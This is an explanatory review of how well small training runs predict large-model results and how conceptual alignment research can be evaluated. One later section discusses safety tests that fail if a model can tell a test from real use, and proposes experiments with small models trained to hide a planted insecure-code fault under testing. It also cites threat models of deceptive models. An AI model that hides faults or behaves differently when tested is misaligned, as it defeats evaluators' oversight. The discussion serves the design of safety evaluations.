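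Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer another explanation for sudden jumps in ability. They trained tiny models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned a general method. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, but researchers who train only one model per size see a jump when a run first succeeds. The clusters remained when the team replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. Models with only one layer never succeeded, however wide they were, so the task also required a minimum capacity.

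The team found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, an open language model. They took the version with 500 million parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights, and trained it further on news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, the models formed two clusters, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the models in the lower cluster had failed to produce valid answers. Much of the gap therefore reflects whether a model learned the answer format rather than what it knew. Format may also explain why answer probabilities on MMLU were informative in DataDecide's tiny models but not in Du and colleagues' models.

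A tester who runs each version only once can easily miss such an effect. If worked solutions raise the chance of success from 10% to 20%, both runs will fail 72% of the time. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 200 runs of each version, which is practical only for very small models.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a Transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong argument against the mirage view. The result shows that some abilities require a certain depth, but a shallower model might still earn partial credit under a smoother metric.

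*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in smooth metrics, in losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations during training. Researchers don't yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### How well benchmark scores extrapolate

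Even when small models score above chance, their scores may not predict those of larger ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models at different scales. On 18 (39%), scores followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, varied too much to fit a curve, showed no trend or jumped.

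The trend also depended on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the earlier study but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's models. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide's models but a clearer one in the earlier study, whose models covered a wider range of losses. A flat line may therefore mean only that the small runs had losses too similar to reveal a trend.

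A small model can show which of two recipes is better even when a task's scaling curve is S-shaped, which Lourie, Hu and Cho count as irregular. Irregular scaling mainly makes it hard to predict how large a gain will be or when an ability will appear. The 39% is therefore not the share of tasks on which small runs pick the better recipe. It also comes from one set of models and tasks.

Poor tuning can also hide a trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. No law was visible when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. The fit was imprecise with 64 combinations and accurate only with 256.

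Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four random settings therefore gives a 73% chance of finding a good one at the larger size but only a 28% chance at the smaller. Reaching 73% at the smaller size takes 16 settings. The smallest models train in under an hour on one graphics processor, so testers should search thoroughly before concluding that small models are uninformative.

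### Training failures of large runs

Large runs can also fail during training. The loss may climb instead of falling, and sometimes it never recovers. Testing a concept about preventing such failures presents a problem similar to the floor, because small models at ordinary settings may train smoothly with or without the proposed change.

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found a way to make small models fail. One of the failures they studied begins in the score that attention gives a pair of tokens:

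z = q·k/√d.

Here q and k are vectors computed from the two tokens, and d is the number of entries in each. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 73% and 27%, but scores of 200 and 100 put virtually all the weight on one token. When scores grow this large, training can break down. Engineers had seen this problem in a vision model with 22 billion parameters.

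Wortsman and colleagues made much smaller models fail in the same way by raising the learning rate. The large model's remedy, rescaling q and k to a standard size before comparing them, also worked in the small models. The team reproduced a second failure, in the output layer, using a model with only 2.4 million parameters. Two methods that perform equally well in a small model at ordinary settings can therefore differ clearly at harsher ones, such as a higher learning rate.

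They also predicted a failure by fitting a curve, at each learning rate, to how the largest attention score grew with model size. Every run with a score above 10,000 had failed, and the curve for a learning rate of 0.01 was about to cross that value. They predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would fail at this rate without the remedy. When they trained it, it failed with a score close to the forecast. This is only one confirmed prediction, but it suggests a way to forecast failures by extrapolating a quantity inside the network, which may grow steadily even when the loss gives little warning.

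Later work has extended the approach to other failures and remedies. *MSign* (2026) reproduces sudden training collapse in four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters and reports that a new optimizer prevented it in all four. The remedy that Wortsman and colleagues tested is still in use. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports adding it to a model for tabular data after attention scales grew too large in longer runs and bigger models.

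Wortsman and colleagues studied slow failures rather than sudden spikes in the loss. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that the learning rate determines which kind of instability appears, so testers have to choose a rate that produces the kind they want to study. They also need to check that a remedy improves the final model, because counting spikes alone could lead them to approve a harmful change. In the paper's experiments, skipping as few as 0.2% of the tokens removed the major spikes but left the training loss worse.

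Other failures depend on the length of the run. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) reports failures caused by storing numbers with very few bits, mainly in larger models that train for longer. If a failure had, for example, a 1 in 500,000 chance of starting at each step, it would affect about 2% of runs with 10,000 steps and 86% of runs with a million. A higher learning rate would make such a failure visible in short runs only if it made the failure more likely at each step.

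### Ways to get small models off the floor

Smoother metrics require no extra training, but how well they work in small models varies widely by task. In DataDecide, answer probabilities from models trained with 0.01% of the target's compute gave useful predictions on several benchmarks, but not in mathematics. Du and colleagues found tasks where even the probability of the correct answer improves only once a model's loss falls below a threshold. On those tasks, models above the threshold show almost no differences to compare.

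For a concept about network design or optimizers, testers can often compare losses instead of benchmark scores, because loss can improve even while benchmark scores remain at chance. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. Testers can't use this shortcut for the concept about worked solutions, because that concept changes the training data. The shortcut may also fail for very different network designs.

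Fine-tuning can make an ability appear earlier. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took checkpoints of the open model OpenLLaMA that scored near chance and trained them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning examples moved the threshold further. The team described each score by

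score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss and E is the loss at which the ability appears. They then modelled how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k·(log D)^α + C.

Reducing D to the handful of examples in a prompt gives a forecast of when the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

Using only checkpoints with 3 billion parameters, the team predicted the threshold for larger models to within 0.1 in loss on all four benchmarks. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. It worked up to 4.3 times the compute of the best remaining checkpoint on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on the grammar test CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. All of these are far below the roughly 44-fold gap between DataDecide's small and target models.

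An error of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. For APPS, a hard programming benchmark, Snell and colleagues predicted that LLaMA 2 would rise above chance at a loss 0.15 below that of its 70-billion-parameter version, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 corresponds to nearly a factor of three in size, although the factor would be smaller for smaller models. Nobody has checked the forecast, because Meta released no LLaMA 2 model that large.

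The team also used the method to compare training data, which is closer to testing a concept. Using small checkpoints, they correctly predicted that the second version of OpenLLaMA would rise above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. This is encouraging, but a random guess would have had a 50% chance of getting this single comparison right. Fine-tuning could also hide the effect of some concepts. If testers fine-tune both models on arithmetic problems with written solutions, the model that had never seen worked solutions may catch up with the one that had.

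Testers can also start from a strong model that is already above the floor. They would train one copy on text with worked solutions and another on text without them. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, fewer than one of DataDecide's target runs took. To test a concept about prompting, they may not need to train anything.

But the result may not apply to models trained from scratch. A strong model's training data probably already included many worked solutions, so a billion more tokens of them may add little, even if such text matters a lot early in training. Zhao and colleagues also started from an existing model in their Qwen2.5 experiments, but they studied variation between seeds. They did not measure how often the better of two recipes in such a test is also better when researchers train models from scratch with both, so the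 method's decision accuracy is unknown.

### Signs that small runs are blind to a concept

The best way to check whether small runs can predict large-run results on an ability is to use control pairs, where testers already know which option wins on that ability in large runs. With 20 such pairs, small runs with a decision accuracy of 80% will pick at least 14 winners about 91% of the time, while small runs that do no better than chance will do so only about 6% of the time. Testers should run the controls before they see the concept's results, so that nobody can dismiss unwelcome results by saying the small runs couldn't detect the difference.

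Control pairs will often be hard to find, and testers then have to rely on weaker signs.

| Sign in the small runs | Likely reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds change the winner of a pair about half the time | Noise is larger than the effect | A smoother metric or a larger test |
| Scores and answer probabilities stay at chance at every size | The models lack the ability | Fine-tuning or a stronger starting model |
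| Multiple-choice scores are well below chance | The models cannot follow the answer format | A different format, or practice with this one |
| A few seeds succeed and the rest fail completely | The models are near the threshold | Comparing the share of successful seeds |
| The concept's mechanism never operates, for example because no run becomes unstable | The small runs lack the necessary conditions | A higher learning rate or longer runs |

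*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several more checks before claiming emergence, and they are just as useful for finding blindness. Testers can score easy and hard questions separately, since small models may be above chance on the easy ones. They can also vary the prompts and look for internal measurements that change before the score does.

If none of this reveals a difference, testers should leave the affected pairs out of the concept's score and record the concept as untested for that ability. But small runs that pass these checks can still give wrong results. The models that got worse after training on instructions showed a clear effect, so testers would have seen none of the warning signs in the table. They would have needed control pairs or a larger run to discover that the effect reverses.

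## Judging concepts about work that has no experiment

A concept about arithmetic can't be tested on models too small to do arithmetic, but a large enough training run would settle it. Some research can't be settled by a training run of any size. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.) In "number-go-up" work, people check whether a metric such as loss has improved. In normal science, they look at experiments, predictions and mathematics. Conceptual research produces arguments, definitions or framings, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it.

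Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research depends on how people check the work, not on the thinking behind it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it with predictions and mathematics.

AI safety has many examples of work that has no experiment. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a threat model (an account of how a system could come to cause harm) in which training produces a network that pursues its own goals. In 2022, Kenton and colleagues proposed a formal definition of an agent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the popular plan of handing more and more alignment research to AI agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

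Two researchers who define agency differently can train the same model, get the same loss and still disagree. A bigger model would not help, because their definitions don't imply different losses. Building the dangerous system and watching what it does would, in principle, decisively test the threat model and the failing plan, but that is the event people want to prevent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers must therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how well the results apply to the real danger. They call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgment of it is systematically flawed.

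Recent automated research mostly avoids such tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research.

A model trained on conceptual work may still have a rule for telling good work from bad. For example, suppose researchers extract the concept "an argument against a safety plan is stronger when it attacks an assumption that many parts of the plan share". To check it as they would check a concept about training data, they need pairs of arguments with the better one marked, but the available lists mostly record which arguments people approved of.

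### Which proposals researchers prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have motivated these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions.

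Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements with a partner. The team measured agreement by comparing each person's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair.

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't improve this, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. Talking may bring partners' views closer together without bringing them closer to the other pair's. Among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after, but this could be chance because there were only 76 such comparisons before and 65 after.

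The finished benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. On the 85 pairs where the team could check, other researchers' scores gave the same winner 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues use this figure as their estimate of expert performance, but these pairs are clear cases, and experts would agree less often on typical ones.

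Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other 18 models scored as low as 41%, and none was clearly different from chance. Even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill. If 19 models each had an arbitrary but fixed preference on every pair, we would expect the best to score about 60%. The 92 pairs also overlap, since 50 proposals can form at most 25 pairs with no proposal in common. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it used more computation for reasoning, as we would expect from real skill, but the team measured this on the same 92 pairs.

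Some of the models' errors would matter when extracting concepts from them. Although instructed not to, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Models shown examples of earlier judgments often looked for techniques that particular researchers liked, so a concept extracted from them might describe only a reviewer's preference, such as a liking for interpretability.

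These proposals are all for empirical work, so the researchers could ask how the experiments would turn out. Different expectations about questions like that caused 23% of their disagreements, and experiments could settle many of those. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experiment can settle. Purely conceptual proposals would lead to more disagreements of this second kind, so researchers may well agree less about them.

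### How good an argument is

People may find it easier to judge a single argument than a whole project. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected short texts that defend positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, along with critiques of those texts. Experts rated each critique on several scales, including centrality, which measures how much the position depends on the point attacked, and strength, which measures how well the attack succeeds.

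One position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from facts alone, as in this argument: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains a moral claim. Three experts rated the strength of this critique 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because the premise only describes what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. All three experts rated its strength 1. Claude Opus 4 accepted the mistaken first critique and rated it 0.9 overall, while the experts rated it 0.05 or less.

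The experts could often agree on an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. To test this, four to six people rated 52 critiques independently, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Only three large disagreements remained, one about what a text meant, one about how convincing an imagined case was, and one about whether the position already accounted for the objection. But the raters were a small group of colleagues, and Cooper and colleagues accept that others might have given different results.

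Models do better here than on TASTE. GPT-5's error in ranking critiques of the same position was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. This means GPT-5 ordered roughly 77% of the pairs correctly, when pairs with larger gaps between their expert ratings count for more. Part of this accuracy may come from recognizing who wrote a critique, because those written by models are mostly weak and the long ones written by the team are almost always strong. A concept that only detected authorship could pass a test on this dataset, so testers would need to compare critiques from the same source.

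The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques. Epoch AI reports a model's score on it as the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The dataset's creators expect a perfect judge to score only about 85, because the expert ratings are noisy.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines this score with two other tests. One has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which, for example, someone has accurately predicted what the model will do. The other checks whether a model's answers are consistent. If a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A, we can tell that at least one of the probabilities is wrong without knowing whether A is true. As of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

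Researchers can also test an extracted concept for consistency by rewording an argument without changing its content and checking whether the concept's score changes. A large change means the score depends on the wording. The concept may still be false if the score stays about the same, because a false rule can also give consistent scores.

Even accurate ratings of arguments wouldn't show which research is worth doing, because a critique can decisively refute a position that nobody needs to hold.

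### Citations and journals

Experts' time is expensive, so other studies use existing records. TastyBench, a 2025 benchmark that Baig and colleagues cite, ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gather citations. It covers the first 15 months of 38 papers on training language models by reinforcement learning. Three leading models that read a summary of each idea predicted this ranking about equally poorly. One that read each paper's introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, produced a ranking that had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real one.

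Citations measure how much other researchers use or discuss a paper. For a new training method, citations are at least related to whether it works, since people tend to drop methods that fail. For an argument, they are less closely related to whether it is sound. A provocative threat model can receive hundreds of citations from papers that reject it, and a definition can spread because a well-known group adopted it.

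Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) similarly object in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that citations build up over years and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' contacts, none of which shows whether an idea is worth pursuing. They used the journal as the label instead. They reduced published papers to short pitches containing only the research question and theoretical framing, then asked models to predict which of four tiers the journal belonged to. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

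| Judge of 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Average of 11 leading models without fine-tuning | 31.1% |

Across eight social sciences, the best fine-tuned model in each field scored between 55.0% and 85.5%. Human judges of the management pitches hardly agreed with one another, but the models could still learn a pattern from thousands of past decisions. A concept extracted from one of these models might describe something editors do but can't put into words, much as AlphaZero's concepts went beyond what grandmasters could explain.

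But the pattern is about where papers are published, and Gong and colleagues call a journal's tier a proxy for evaluation by the field, not a measure of true quality. Editors also saw the methods and results, which the pitches leave out. If fashionable topics appear more often in top journals, a model can score well by recognising them. Every pitch comes from a published paper, so the labels don't cover ideas that every journal rejected or that nobody wrote up.

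### What approval cannot reveal

Preferences, citations and journal tiers all reflect what people approve of. If a concept is more accurate than those people's judgment, its scores will differ from theirs, and the test will count each difference as an error. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show how unreliable scientific judgment can be, since physicists changed their minds only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A concept that gave aether research low scores in 1880 would have failed any test based on expert preference.

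Agreement between experts doesn't measure their accuracy. Suppose two equally good judges agree on 77% of pairs, as in TASTE, and make independent errors. Each could be picking the better proposal about 87% of the time, but they would agree just as often if each picked the worse proposal 87% of the time. People usually assume the first, probably rightly in most cases, but they can't confirm it from the agreement rate alone. If the judges share errors, because they trained in the same places or read the same papers, their accuracy could be almost anything.

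When a concept conflicts with the results of small training runs, researchers can train a few large models to find out which is right. They have no similar check when a concept conflicts with approval labels. The concept is also unlikely to be independent of the labels, because it comes from a model trained on text by many of the people who gave the labels.

A high score against such labels is therefore good evidence that a concept describes a community's taste. Such a concept can help predict how reviewers will react or sort a large pile of proposals before experts read them. A low score is harder to interpret, because the concept may be worse than the experts or better. To find out which, testers have to look through individual disagreements for any part that can be checked.

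### The parts of a conceptual claim that can be tested

Many conceptual claims contain parts that are not conceptual. Cooper and colleagues give the example of voting theory, where people can prove that a set of requirements for a voting system is contradictory but have to argue about whether those requirements capture fairness. Other claims imply a forecast or an experiment.

The invented concept about shared assumptions shows how to separate these parts. Suppose a company plans to release a model if it passes ten safety tests. Argument A is that all ten tests rely on the assumption that the model can't tell a test from ordinary use. Argument B is that one of the tests has badly worded questions and detects nothing. Argument A scores higher on this concept.

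Part of the dispute is arithmetic. Suppose each test independently misses a dangerous model 20% of the time if the assumption holds, and every test misses it if the assumption is false.

| Situation | Chance that a dangerous model passes all ten tests |
|---|---|
| All ten tests work and the assumption holds | 1 in 10 million |
| Argument B is right, so one test is useless | 1 in 2 million |
| There is a 5% chance that argument A is right | 1 in 20 |

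On these figures, A matters far more than B, even if B is certainly right and A is probably wrong. A would matter less only if its chance of being right were below about 1 in 2.4 million. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the risk can't fall below 5%. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point with the example of ten research papers that all rely on one theory of how AI models behave. Counting them as ten independent pieces of evidence leads to far too much confidence.

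The arithmetic depends on tests with a shared assumption failing together, which a small experiment can check. Researchers could train small models with a planted fault, such as writing insecure code for certain requests, and train half of them to hide it whenever a prompt looks like a test. They would give all the models the ten tests and count how many pass. They would then repair the weakness that A describes, perhaps by replacing some of the tests with records of ordinary use, and separately repair the one that B describes. If the concept is right, the tests will catch more faulty models after the first repair than after the second.

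This prediction could fail because small models may recognise tests so unreliably that each reveals its fault at least once in ten attempts. Repairing the shared weakness would then gain little. An easy nearby negative is "All ten tests are in English", which describes a limitation that every test shares but is harmless if the company will offer the model only in English. If the concept scores this argument as highly as A, it is responding to the words "all ten tests" rather than to a shared weakness.

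One plan can't establish a general rule, so testers would need many plans with different planted weaknesses. Because the testers planted the weaknesses, they know which argument in each pair identifies the more serious one and don't need a vote. Carlsmith suggests a similar method for philosophy, in which people insert subtle mistakes into arguments and see whether others can find them. But testers can only plant weaknesses they have thought of.

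Judging whether real models will recognise tests calls for forecasts. Before a new model comes out, people can write down how likely it is to behave differently in tests and in ordinary use, and say how they will measure the difference. Forecasts take time and produce few results, because each new model provides only one result per question. Researchers can get results sooner by asking a model with an early training cut-off to forecast events that have happened since.

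Old conceptual research offers another set of known answers. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now test some once purely theoretical hypotheses about deceptive models. Bowkis and colleagues propose using finished research that postdates a model's training data. Testers could extract a concept from an older model and see whether it favours the claims that later experiments supported. But this sample includes only claims that became testable, and the concept may not work for those that haven't.

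Small experiments cannot settle other parts of the dispute. A planted fault may be easier or harder to detect than one that arises on its own in a far more capable model, and nobody can safely build a dangerous model to compare them. The 5% figure is a guess that results from small models can inform but not replace. People also have to decide whether the harms the ten tests measure are the ones that matter. If they are not, the company could still release a dangerous model even if every experiment described here succeeded.

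The same problem affects outcome predictors in this field. Bowkis and colleagues consider training a model to predict the results of honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn what makes models honest. They conclude that such training cannot be better than the tests. A concept extracted from that model would have the same limit.

### Whether untestable work deserves priority

Some people conclude, more simply, that researchers should give low priority to conceptual work with no testable consequence. Carlsmith reports meeting people who consider conceptual alignment research basically irrelevant and others who consider it the only kind that matters. The case for giving it low priority is strong. Philosophers have argued over the same questions for centuries with little agreement, and people in a field without experiments can reward clever mistakes for a long time. Working on arguments that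 nobody can check also leaves researchers less time for arguments that somebody can.

One reply is that ordinary science needs conceptual work too. A reader makes this point in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. The reader had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after release and found very different numbers. The reader then imagines "Emma the Empirical Fundamentalist", who rejects conceptual work and learns only from data. If one of the published numbers depends on an unstated false assumption, Emma won't expose it by repeating the same measurement. Someone has to notice the assumption before anyone can test it. The example therefore supports conceptual work that leads to tests, but it gives little support to conceptual work that never will.

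A better reply is that people have to judge some arguments before they can test them. Under Carlsmith's definition, research is conceptual if no test is available when people need to evaluate it, even if one becomes available later. The early arguments about deceptive models were conceptual in this sense, and without them researchers might not have known which experiments to run. Bowkis and colleagues add that some decisions can't wait for a test, because people would discover that the safety assessment was wrong by releasing a dangerous model. Refusing to consider untested arguments would mean releasing the model as if they were all mistaken.

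Carlsmith accepts part of the objection. He expects that safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will require a good deal of conceptual research. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that they have no way to test. He would use automated empirical research to improve methods for evaluating arguments, then rely on those methods for the conceptual work. This order seems sensible as long as the empirical work produces better methods before anyone has to make decisions that depend on them.

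The objection is stronger against an extracted concept than against a researcher's argument, because a critic can find the weak step in written reasoning, while a direction in a model's activations gives only a score. If the concept about shared assumptions gives a high score to an argument that nobody can test, that is a reason to read the argument early, but people still have to judge its reasoning.
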